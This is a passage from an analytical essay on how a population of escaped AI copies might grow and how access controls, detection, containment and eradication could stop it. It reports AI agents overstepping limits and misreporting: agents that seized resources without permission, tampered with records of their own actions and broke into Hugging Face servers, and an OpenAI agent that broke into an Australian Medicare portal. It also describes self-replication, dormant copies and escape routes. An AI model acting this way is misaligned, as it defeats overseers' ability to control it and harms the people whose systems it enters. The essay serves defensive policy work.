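Pilz and colleagues' other main assumption is that everyone has to train their own models. This probably overstates the lead because, as they acknowledge, it leaves out open-weight models, which a rogue population could run without training anything.

GLM-5.3, the best of these at hacking in October 2026, is good enough to do damage despite its lag of six to seven months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which the model studied security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. Without human help, it worked out what the fixes were for and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen files from the computer of anyone who opened the model's web page in one of those versions. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome.

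The best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, according to *Epoch AI's top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. If this lag and that of larger open models both hold, a new ability takes about half a year to reach open-weight models and perhaps another half a year to reach models that run on a good gaming computer.

The economist Alex Tabarrok is less worried about open models. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), he points out that the newest closed models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of ability. Defenders using them could therefore do the same work as the rogue copies for less money, and also do work that the rogue copies could not. This is a good argument about relative scarcity, but it does not make the rogue copies any more expensive to run.

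### Ovens, televisions and gaming computers

In October 2026 Anthropic warned that AI models may be able to copy themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens and televisions within months. According to Euronews' *Anthropic warns AI will soon self-replicate and spread beyond data centres* (2026), the company thought this would make the models difficult to stop if they started carrying out cyberattacks. If models could run on such devices, controls on AI chips would hardly matter, because there are so many ovens and televisions and nobody checks who buys them.

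Memory makes this unlikely for a large model. Even with each weight stored in half a byte, Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 GB. If a smart television has 4 GB of memory, the weights would fill 125 of them. With the same 50-millisecond delays as the scattered servers, passing each token through all 125 would take about six seconds, and a 1,000-token answer would take an hour and three-quarters.

One television could run a small model. If 2 GB were free for weights, the television could hold about 4 billion parameters, a seventh as many as the smallest model that copied itself in Palisade's experiment. If it could read 20 GB of memory a second, it would produce at most ten tokens a second. A data center also has the advantage of serving many users each time it reads the weights. In Epoch AI's simplified calculation, a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips reads 500 GB of weights in under a millisecond and can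 usefully serve about 870 users with each reading.

Better algorithms will help small devices, but probably less than falling prices suggest. Many recent models save computation by using only some of their weights for each token, but all the weights still have to be in memory. If the memory needed for a given ability falls by a factor of four a year, a model like Palisade's, which would take up 13.5 GB at half a byte per weight, would fit into 2 GB in about 17 months. A model like Kimi K2.6 would take four years. On these assumptions, even the weakest of these models is further than "months away" from running on a television.

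The warning is more plausible if the devices only have to help a model running elsewhere. An oven could send queries to a captured computer, as the printers did in the Toronto worm experiment, and attack other devices on its home network. This would make the population harder to remove but would not raise the compute ceiling, because the model would still need a chip capable of running it.

Gaming computers are a bigger problem for access controls than ovens, since some of them can already run useful models. Once a capable model is small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card, it can run on a whole class of hardware that the controls don't cover. Suppose a population could use 100,000 data-center chips without controls and 10,000 with them, so that F is 10. If it could also hijack home computers equivalent to 50,000 chips, it would have 150,000 without controls and 60,000 with them, and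 F would fall to 2.5. With g at 7.5, the delay would drop from nearly 14 months to five and a half.

### Tighter control of new chips

Controls are also becoming stricter, at least for exports, and Wijk expected producers to handle newer chips more carefully than older ones. That extra care would soon apply to most of the world's compute. If total compute keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, today's chips will make up 38 percent of the total in a year, 15 percent in two years and 6 percent in three.

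Suppose governments secured every new chip from now on, leaving a rogue AI population with only the chips it already had. In two years, its share of world compute would fall by 85 percent. But if models became 3 to 10 times more efficient each year, those chips could then run 9 to 100 times as many copies of equal ability. The population would be much weaker relative to everyone else, but it could still grow past a fixed N*.

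Current rules are far from perfect control. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Tighter export rules would therefore do little to stop a rogue AI from using an American front company to rent chips in the United States, which has the world's largest supply.

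## When slower growth becomes no growth, and what a delay is worth

Until a rogue AI population reaches its compute ceiling, its size depends on how fast copies start new ones and how fast defenders remove them. Access controls mainly slow the copying. Whether that prevents a takeover or only delays it depends on how fast defenders remove copies.

### An illustrative model

In a simple model, each copy starts new ones at an average rate of b a day, and defenders remove copies at a rate of d a day. A population of N copies gains about bN copies a day and loses about dN, so on average it grows if b is greater than d and shrinks if b is smaller. Growing from N₀ copies to N takes

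t = ln(N / N₀) / (b − d) days.

Nobody has measured b or d for rogue AI, so the values here are made up. With b = 0.10 and d = 0.04, on average a copy starts a new one every 10 days and survives for 25 days, so it leaves 2.5 successors. Palisade's agents copied themselves in under an hour, so these values describe copies that spend most of their time earning money and looking for hardware. The population grows by about 6 percent a day and takes about 115 days to go from 100 copies to 100,000.

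Suppose identity checks double the time it takes to get hardware, which halves b to 0.05. Each copy then leaves only 1.25 successors, the population grows by 1 percent a day, and the same growth takes about 691 days. Halving b makes growth six times slower because defenders still remove copies at the same rate. The checks delay the growth by 576 days, or about 19 months.

It has also made the defenders' job much easier. Without the control, they would have to raise d from 0.04 to more than 0.10 to make the population shrink, an increase of over 150 percent. With the control, they need to raise it above 0.05, an increase of just over 25 percent.

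Computer viruses have a similar threshold. According to a short history of malware in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), Kephart and White treated a virus as an epidemic in a network. They showed that it persists only above a threshold set by how often machines come into contact and how fast they are cured.

### Where delay turns into prevention

The same control can slow the growth of one population and prevent another from growing at all. The table shows how long a population takes to grow from 100 copies to 100,000 at different removal rates.

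| Removal rate d (per day) | Without the control (b = 0.10) | With the control (b = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 86 days | 230 days |
| 0.04 | 115 days | 691 days |
| 0.045 | 126 days | 3.8 years |
| 0.049 | 135 days | 19 years |
| 0.05 | 138 days | No growth on average |
| 0.06 | 173 days | Shrinks by 1 percent a day |
| 0.12 | Shrinks by 2 percent a day | Shrinks by 7 percent a day |

The delay grows as d approaches b and becomes permanent when d reaches b. People who disagree about whether controls would prevent a takeover or only delay it might therefore disagree about very little, perhaps only whether defenders remove 4 or 5 percent of copies a day.

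The longest delays are also the least reliable. If d fell from 0.049 to 0.04, the 19 years would shrink to less than two. A control could itself cause that drop by driving copies onto hardware that nobody monitors.

### Why the first few copies matter most

Averages don't account for luck, which matters a lot when there are only a few copies. Even if b is greater than d, defenders may happen to remove all the copies before they multiply.

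To find the chance of this, let q be the probability that a single copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. The next thing to happen to the copy is either its removal, with probability d/(b + d), or the start of a second copy, with probability b/(b + d). In the second case, both copies' lines have to die out, which has probability q². So

q = d/(b + d) + q² × b/(b + d).

The solutions are q = 1 and q = d/b, and the smaller one applies. If the population starts with n copies and their fates are independent, it dies out only if all n lines do, which has probability (d/b)^n.

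Epidemiologists, too, often treat the start of an outbreak as a branching process, an approach Jacob (2010) reviews in *Branching Processes*. In *Modelling the Transmission Dynamics of Tuberculosis in the Ashanti Region of Ghana*, the chance that an outbreak from one infectious person dies out is 1/R₀, where R₀ is the average number of people that one case infects. For a rogue population, the equivalent of R₀ is b/d, the average number of successors per copy.

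| Copies at the start | Chance of dying out without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% |
| 5 | 1% | 33% |
| 20 | About 1 in 90 million | 1.2% |
| 100 | Practically zero | About 2 in 10 billion |

With five copies, the control raises the chance that they all die out by luck from about 1 percent to 33 percent, but with a hundred it makes no practical difference. Simulated virus infections follow the same pattern. In *Probability of early infection extinction depends linearly on the virus clearance rate*, infections almost always either died out at the very start or grew explosively, and almost never died out once five to ten cells had been infected.

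A population growing at 6 percent a day takes about 50 days to go from five copies to a hundred. A government that took those 50 days to bring in identity checks would still slow the growth, but it would lose the one-in-three chance that the population would disappear even if removal didn't improve. This supports Segerie and Gédéon's view that such checks help most early on.

The formula probably understates the chance of dying out, because real copies don't fail independently. If one stolen bank card pays for all five copies, the bank can stop them all by cancelling it. But more than one population may escape. If three populations of five copies escaped separately, the chance that all three died out would be only about 3.5 percent, even with the control.

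New escapes could also sustain a population that would otherwise shrink. With b = 0.05 and d = 0.06, for example, a steady supply of one escaped copy a day would keep about 100 running, and ten a day would keep about 1,000. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves that the number of unauthorised copies can even keep growing when each leaves fewer than one successor, as long as a growing authorised population keeps producing new escapes.

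### When copies help each other

The simple model assumes that each copy is equally good at starting new ones, however many others there are. But copies that work together might do better. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models a population of AI agents that hack into computers to run more agents. If the agents work alone, the population grows only if it gains agents faster than it loses them, whatever its size, as in the simple model.

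If agents share discoveries and divide up the work, a larger group is more likely to succeed, and there can be a critical size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows. The growth doesn't require any agent to become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer than goldfish on their own.

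In Crawley and Tanaka's main example, a group of 16 agents has a 10 percent chance of success at each joint attempt to add more agents, but it needs 20 percent to replace its losses. Doubling the group cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4 percent, so a group reaches 20 percent at a critical size of about 463 agents.

A control that reduced the number of new agents from each success would raise the critical size, because the agents would have to succeed more often to replace their losses, and that would take a bigger group. In this example, cutting the number by 20 percent raises the critical size from 463 to about 2,900, and halving it raises the critical size to about 1.7 million.

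Customer checks would have little effect on the hacking that Crawley and Tanaka consider, but the same equations could describe AIs that cooperate in running fake companies to rent chips. Access controls would then look much more effective than they do in the simple model. If the controls halved the additions to a population of 10,000 that had been growing, the population would start to shrink.

These figures depend heavily on how much the agents gain from working together. If the gain were twice as strong, the critical size would be 86 without the control and about 5,200 with it. Better models would also lower the critical size. If the group of 16 started with a 20 percent chance of success instead of 10, the critical size with the control would fall from 1.7 million to about 59,000.

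Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy and do not claim to know whether any real population is near a threshold. They point out that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, but has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of up to 16 agents. They want developers to increase the number of agents gradually and measure how hacking ability changes with group size.

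A critical size would also make it easier to recover from an outbreak. In the simple model, if defenders removed 99 percent of 100,000 copies and then went back to their usual removal rate, the remaining 1,000 would grow back to 100,000 in 77 days without the control and 461 days with it. If 1,000 was below the critical size, the remaining copies would dwindle instead. Defenders would then not need to find every copy, which Segerie considered nearly impossible.

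### What a delay buys if removal never improves

In the simple model, if d stays at 0.04 permanently and 100,000 copies are enough for a takeover, the control postpones the takeover by 19 months but does not prevent it.

The delay is still worth something. If the takeover would have killed everyone, postponing it by 19 months gives eight billion people a total of more than 12 billion extra years of life, a benefit few policies could match. But for someone who cares mainly about whether humanity keeps control of its long-term future, the delay hardly matters unless people use it to change the outcome.

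A delay also gives people more time to learn about the threat. Suppose defenders first notice the population when it has 1,000 copies. They have 77 days before it reaches 100,000 copies without the control, and 461 days with the control. They can use that time to study the copies, trace their payments and debate how to respond.

However, the slower population takes 230 days to reach 1,000 copies, compared with 38 for the faster one, so the first clear warning comes more than six months later. A population that grows by 1 percent a day might also look like a minor nuisance for a long time.

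### How much improvement would be enough

The value of the delay changes a lot if defenders are getting better. Suppose they increase the removal rate by 25 percent a year, starting from 0.04 when the population has 100 copies.

Without the control, the improvement delays the population from reaching 100,000 copies by only three days, from day 115 to day 118. With both, growth slows until the population peaks at about 660 copies after a year, when d overtakes b. The population then shrinks, and its average falls below one copy after about two years and eight months. Neither the control nor the improvement would have been enough alone.

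With the control, defenders could improve much more slowly and still succeed. If the removal rate rises by a constant percentage each year, they have about three years and eight months to raise it by 25 percent before the population reaches 100,000. That is an improvement of a little over 6 percent a year. Without the control, they would have to multiply the rate by 2.5 in about 200 days.

Defenders may improve in jumps instead, for example by inventing a tool that finds most copies. If they have a 20 percent chance each year of making a discovery that lets them defeat the population, their chance of making it in time is about 7 percent with 115 days and 34 percent with 691 days. The control therefore reduces the chance of a takeover from about 93 percent to 66 percent. On these assumptions it is worth having, but a takeover is still the most likely outcome.

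### What defenders could do with the time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that restrictions on AI systems become less effective as those systems get cheaper to build, because governments would have to oversee more and more small developers. It recommends that society also adapt by reducing the harm that a given AI ability does once it has spread. The three kinds of adaptation are avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage.

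All three could help against a rogue population. Better detection of break-ins would help defenders find copies, which would raise d. If owners patched their systems, copies would find it harder to hijack hardware, which would lower b. Patching might also raise N*, the number of copies needed for a takeover. Defenders could use AI for both detection and patching. Backup systems and quick repairs would not affect the number of copies, but they would limit the damage copies could do.

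Society does some of this without a plan, but Bernardi and colleagues think it usually takes deliberate effort. Pedestrian deaths in the United Kingdom fell partly because people became more careful near cars, but also because of speed limits and safety campaigns. A delay would similarly be of little use if nobody were responsible for using it.

Preparation can also make leaders more willing to act. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes stronger food and medicine supplies and more backup power, so that shutting down networks would do less harm. A government that expected a shutdown to cause hunger might refuse to order one until it was too late, but with secure food supplies it might order one while the AI population was still small. In the model, that shutdown is a large, sudden rise in d.

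Developers could use the time to make models safer, so that fewer try to escape. The economist Li Gan includes this benefit in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models an agreement between rival countries to pause AI development. Gan assumes that knowledge from safety research keeps reducing the risk from later, stronger models. In the model, a year of research at the usual pace reduces the risk at each later level of AI ability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. This figure comes from fitting the model to an imagined scenario, so it is weak evidence of how productive safety research really is. Safer new models also would not reduce the threat from copies that had already escaped.

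The government also has to learn of the danger early enough to use the delay. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that society's defences depend on how much warning a developer gives the government before a dangerous ability reaches malicious or careless people. If access controls slowed a rogue population by 19 months but its developer kept the escape secret for 18, the government would have only one month of that delay left to prepare.

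### What would make the time worth less

Rogue copies can also use the time, for example, to prepare the dormant copies that Segerie worried about. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights across many people's devices and leaves behind a small program that follows the news. When the program detects that governments are relaxing their emergency measures, it reassembles the AI.

Dormant copies don't need to earn money or communicate, so defenders would have few signs to look for. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting emergency measures before removing the threat would let the AI start over. The restarted AI might even be in a better position than before, because it could learn from its failed attempt. A slow-growing population would have more time to prepare dormant copies, although it would have fewer copies to do the work.

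Copies may also get better at avoiding removal. If this lowered d by 20 percent a year, growth from 100 to 100,000 would take 457 days with the control and 113 without it, and the delay would fall from 19 months to about 11. Natural selection could cause some of this improvement even if no copy learned anything. Something similar may happen in epidemics. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* reaches the conclusion in its title by comparing how likely virus variants are to survive at different levels of social contact.

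Cheaper hardware would have a similar effect to better hiding, because the same income would pay for more new copies. If b rose by 25 percent a year with or without the control, the delay would shrink to about ten months. Gan finds the same problem for international agreements. At the start of a pause, a country that secretly broke the agreement would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Two years later it would need less than six, because its stock of chips would have kept growing.

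People might also put less effort into detection or safety research once a control was in place, but their effort would have to fall a lot before the control did more harm than good. In the discovery example, the control would leave people worse off only if complacency cut the yearly chance of making the discovery from 20 percent to less than about 4. That could happen if governments treated access controls as a full solution and cancelled their other plans. A smaller drop, from 20 percent to 10, would still leave an 18 percent chance of making the discovery in time, compared with 7 percent without the control.

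### Fast spread and small numbers

All these delays depend on the population growing slowly to begin with, and worms can spread much faster. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that Code Red reached hundreds of thousands of computers in less than a day, and that Slammer infected most of the vulnerable ones in about ten minutes. Halving Slammer's speed would have given defenders roughly another ten minutes.

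Palisade built a public simulator that applies the copying times and success rates from its experiment to an unlimited supply of easy targets. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours in the simulator, doubling about every 53 minutes. At that speed, going from 100 copies to 100,000 takes less than nine hours, and a control that halved the growth rate would add less than nine hours more. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, so with or without the control, the number of copies would reach 100,000 long before the typical victim noticed.

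Palisade presents the simulation as an upper limit. A real population would probably grow very quickly at first and then much more slowly once it had to earn money or find harder targets. Access controls could lengthen only the slow phase.

The model also assumes that danger depends on the number of copies, which may be wrong. Gruetzemacher classifies hostile AIs by how capable they are and how deeply they have embedded themselves in infrastructure. One type is a large but unsophisticated swarm. Another is a highly capable AI that has just escaped and still depends on hardware that defenders can identify. This second type could be very dangerous with only a few copies, but defenders would briefly have a chance to stop it.

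Access controls might lengthen that period, though not by much if the AI needed to grow only a little. At the same rates as before, going from 100 copies to 200 takes 12 days without the control and 69 days with it. If 200 copies were enough for a takeover, the control would delay it by 58 days instead of 19 months.

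## How well rogue AI can be detected, contained and eradicated today

The removal rates used so far are invented, because nobody has yet had to remove a rogue AI population. The best evidence on how well people would do it comes from plans, exercises and a few incidents in which AI agents on authorised compute got into other people's systems. Defenders have to notice the AI, stop it from spreading and destroy every copy that could restart it. Somebody also has to decide that this is worth doing.

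### Warning signs

Governments and AI developers have not agreed on what the start of a loss of control would look like. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) found no consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs best indicate it. Developers do most of the detection themselves, by testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards, and independent evaluators check only some of this work. But a model may behave differently in a test than in real use, and often nobody monitors an open-weight model after someone downloads and modifies it.

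Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Suppose a cloud provider discovered 40 copies of one model running under a dozen false names. It could close the accounts, but neither it nor the police would have an agreed way to tell whether this was fraud or a national emergency. If the number of copies was growing by 6 percent a day, it would rise by about 50 percent during a week spent deciding how to respond.

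The RAND report recommends that governments consider mandatory reporting of incidents, that developers hold regular drills, and that everyone involved share more information, including about who is using compute.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a shared warning scale, adapted from a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of approaching threats. The institute, a nonprofit, lists seven behaviours to watch for:

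- secretly pursuing goals of its own
- manipulating people
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown or replacement
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation
- gradually drifting away from its intended behaviour

All seven have already appeared in experiments or in real use. The level of warning depends on where they appear and how often.

| Level | What people have observed |
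|---|---|
| 0 | No warning signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Warning signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, the harm is large, and few options for containment remain |

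The incidents of 2026 are difficult to place on this scale because it treats testing and real use as separate, and in July the two overlapped. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But they took resources without permission, tampered with records of their own actions and broke into another company's servers, which suggests level 4.

The scale also measures how models behave rather than how many copies are loose, so 50 well-hidden copies could produce the same warning level as 5,000. That makes it more useful for judging whether an escape is likely than for finding the copies afterwards. The institute has left concrete countermeasures for later publications.

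Many policymakers would need the problem explained to them before they could use any scale. The institute ran two tabletop exercises that included elements of a loss of control, and concluded that there was a real gap in people's knowledge of the possible consequences. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that developers quickly locked down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control still lagged behind AI capabilities at the end of 2026.

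### Ninety-two days in Australia

An OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government website shows how long detection can take even when the developer has records of what the AI did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released in November. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. After it failed to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data there.

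| What happened | Date in Australia | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI had recorded the incident internally | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security team read the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The team confirmed the security flaw | 15 September | 88 |
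| The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials had heard | 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice that its agent had broken into a Medicare portal. It found the break-in while reviewing billions of earlier runs, a review it began after the Hugging Face attack, so without that attack it might have taken much longer. It then took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI had wanted to finish investigating first and now thinks it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Its email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. According to Bot Mutiny, the agency did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, 12 days after the email arrived.

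Institutions this slow have a chance of containing escaped copies only if the copies multiply slowly. If a population of 100 copies had grown by 6 percent a day over those 92 days, it would have reached about 25,000 by the time the prime minister's office heard. With identity checks slowing growth to 1 percent a day, as in the earlier example, it would have reached about 250.

About five weeks of the delay would be easy to remove with a law requiring developers to report within a day or two to an office that is always staffed. The first 54 days are harder to remove, because developers can't report something that nobody has noticed.

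The breach is only indirect evidence of how long a rogue copy would survive. It was easier to detect in one respect, because OpenAI could search its own records, whereas a developer would have no records of a copy running on a stranger's server. It was harder to detect in another, because the agent seems to have been inside the portal for about an hour, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had kept any access. A rogue copy has to keep renting or hijacking hardware for as long as it runs, which gives defenders many more chances to notice it.

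### Cutting off an escaped AI

Once defenders know about a rogue AI, they can try to take away the infrastructure it depends on. Gruetzemacher names five kinds that an AI would need to operate worldwide: data centers, networks, robots, factories and power. He divides containment into three classes by how much of this infrastructure people would have to shut down.

Class 0 covers targeted measures, up to closing a single data center. A developer can often take these by itself. OpenAI's response to the July attack was a Class 0 measure. In Class 1, governments would close particular computing clusters or whole cloud regions, disconnect parts of the network and disable robots. Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power. It would interrupt medicine, food and water for perhaps billions of people, so Gruetzemacher reserves it for when humanity is about to lose control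 altogether.

He expects few incidents to fall between Class 0 and a broad Class 1 response. An AI that had outgrown one data center would probably have copies in many places, so closing two or three is unlikely to be enough. Containment would therefore require a much broader response from about the moment the AI established itself elsewhere. Gruetzemacher's brief window after an escape, when a capable AI still depends on computers that people can identify, comes just before this point. To use it, defenders would need to know that the AI had escaped, work out where it was renting hardware, and have the authority to switch that hardware off. A provider's customer records would help them find the hardware. But if the developer took 54 days to notice the escape, the window would probably have closed.

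Class 1 measures also assume that the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach. Closing a cloud region might barely affect an AI population spread across hijacked office and home computers. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of many resources before anyone detects it. They consider ordinary security tools such as firewalls and malware scanners essential but possibly insufficient.

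Governments could prepare for AI accidents more easily than for a hostile AI. For accidents, such as trading systems that react to each other too quickly for people to follow, Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers. Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors already have them, and governments could set up similar ones for AI with fairly little political difficulty. An AI that resists shutdown would adapt to an automatic response, so he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each approved at a higher level and kept in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. These steps need the kind of legal authority that governments reserve for national security, and he expects preparing them to be politically difficult.

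Containment also leaves the existing copies in place, and they could start spreading again if people lifted it too soon, so defenders would still have to remove them. If no copy could start a new one and defenders removed 4 percent a day, a population of 1,000 would take about 173 days to fall to an average of one copy. After a month, about 300 would be left. Few governments could keep a large part of the internet switched off for even a month, and nobody would know for certain when the last copy had gone.

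At a removal rate of 10 percent a day, the same job would take about 69 days. Gruetzemacher notes a government could avoid the problem by keeping its restrictions in place indefinitely, or by replacing the computers and network equipment. He doubts anyone would do so unless the incident had already come close to destroying civilisation.

### Removing the remaining copies

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three last resorts against an AI that has spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. He chose measures the United States might be able to take quickly and alone, and concluded that none is likely to be reliable.

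The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse would put about 500 volts across a centimetre of exposed wire, enough to destroy many small components. But a windowless building with metal walls would weaken the field tenfold, and large data centers may shield their equipment especially well. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150.

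Vermeer thinks nobody can know how well the pulse would work without trying it. It might leave many of the AI's chips intact but knock out the power grid, which people would need to stay alive and fight back. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. He concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option, and that cutting power to a particular data center or region would be better whenever defenders know where the AI is.

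An internet shutdown would be less violent but very hard to achieve. Vermeer considers three methods:

- The large networks at the core of the internet could stop telling other networks how to reach them. This would make most of the internet unreachable, but the United States would have to control nearly all of these networks at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- The root servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, could go offline. This is more feasible, because 12 organisations run them and nine of those are based in the United States. However, many networks keep their own copies of the directory, so most lookups would continue to work for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
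- Governments could physically disconnect the internet's main junctions. Closing the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points, as well as satellites and private cables, so the remaining traffic could take other routes.

An internet shutdown would be more certain to harm people than to harm the AI. Banks, emergency services, traffic control and many power and water systems depend on the internet. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its eradication without the internet.

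Vermeer's third option is to use other AI against the rogue AI. One version, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. The other, a hunter/killer AI, would find rogue copies and delete them. He considers these the most likely of his options to work, though nobody has built either one. Both would have to break into other people's computers, and digital vermin would also keep the owners from using them.

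A hunter/killer AI may also need as much independence as the AI it is chasing, in which case it could escape control too. If its makers restrict it enough to prevent that, it may lose. Its main advantage is hardware, because defenders can give it whole data centers while the rogue AI has to gather resources from scattered machines. Ngo's point about relative scarcity applies here, since access controls that keep a population of rogue AIs small also make it an easier target. Gruetzemacher agrees that hunter/killer AIs could be useful, but for removing a rogue AI after containment, because they do not immediately cut it off from what it needs.

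Vermeer's conclusions apply only to the worst case. He deliberately leaves out local measures, and a few hundred copies on rented servers would not require nuclear weapons. A provider could close the accounts and erase the machines, which would remove most of those copies within hours. The hard part would be finding them and any copies of the weights they had stored elsewhere. As the number of copies grows, eradication goes from routine work at a cloud company to measures that might kill more people than they save.

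### Who would give the order

In 2025, RAND ran the same two-hour exercise four times to test how senior officials might respond to rogue AI. The 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest researchers, played the president's top national security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario, which began with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The participants did not know who was responsible until a week later in the story, when they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

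The uncertainty in the first half mattered a great deal because the possible responses were hard to combine. If China had attacked, the participants wanted to prepare for a confrontation over Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks as fast as possible. A capable AI could exploit this by planting evidence against a government. It would not have to fool anyone for long, because with growth of 6 percent a day, the population would more than double during a two-week dispute over who was to blame.

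Participants found some measures that made sense whoever the attacker was, including protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centers the attacker might have compromised. These save time because nobody has to identify the attacker first.

In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down infected machines but thought the government was poorly equipped to do it. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or how to disconnect them safely, and they had no detailed plan to follow. Private companies own most of what they wanted to switch off, and foreign manufacturers would have made some of the robots. Participants wished their government and China's had set up a communication channel in advance. In one run, they realised that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would use to coordinate. They also disagreed about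 whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines.

Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second half of the exercise. That was partly because the scenario had the AI spread everywhere before anyone identified it. The exercise is better evidence that the government lacks plans and tools, since participants would have needed those at any stage.

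A real population might also give officials less reason to act than 26 deaths would. As the 2024 exchange suggested, governments might not hunt down AIs that obey the law and harm nobody. They would have to spend money and perhaps disrupt businesses to prevent harm that had not happened yet, and each could hope that another country would do the work.

Australia's reaction to the Medicare breach is some evidence against this, because it suggests that an incident does not have to hurt many people for a government to respond. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, but the government still treated the incident as serious. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive,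 Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. Information Age adds that the breach led to a government task force and a rapid review, and strengthened the case for an AI safety law in 2027.

But Albanese could complain to a company that was ready to apologise. Nobody could demand an explanation from a rogue AI renting servers through a front company in a third country, and acting against it would take much more effort than a complaint. The response to the breach shows that governments care about misbehaving AI, but that is only part of what a hunt would require.

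Expectations in the United States were low even before these incidents. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* asked 24 American experts to judge 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds in early 2025. The experts were not very optimistic about most of the measures and became more sceptical as the rounds went on. The researchers concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. The survey is nearly two years old, and events since may have changed some of the experts' minds. A bipartisan Senate bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, already named loss of control as something the Department of Energy might have to evaluate.

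### Whether removal is getting faster

Most of the improvements in 2026 apply to AI that developers run themselves. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the Medicare hack and promised stronger safeguards, help with Australia's cyber defences, and work with the government on how to identify and disclose such incidents. The company is also setting up an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told members of parliament the following week about new internal measures against rogue agents.

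The review that uncovered the Medicare breach was also an improvement, though it came late. OpenAI searched billions of old runs and found a break-in that the portal's owner had apparently missed. Together with the automatic shutdown systems now in testing, the review suggests that developers are getting faster at finding and stopping misbehaving AI on authorised compute.

Planning has also increased. Gruetzemacher notes that researchers published most of the work on responding to a loss of control within about a year of his own May 2026 paper. Governments now have several frameworks to choose from, but none seems to have become a working system with the staff, legal powers and regular drills that the removal rate depends on.

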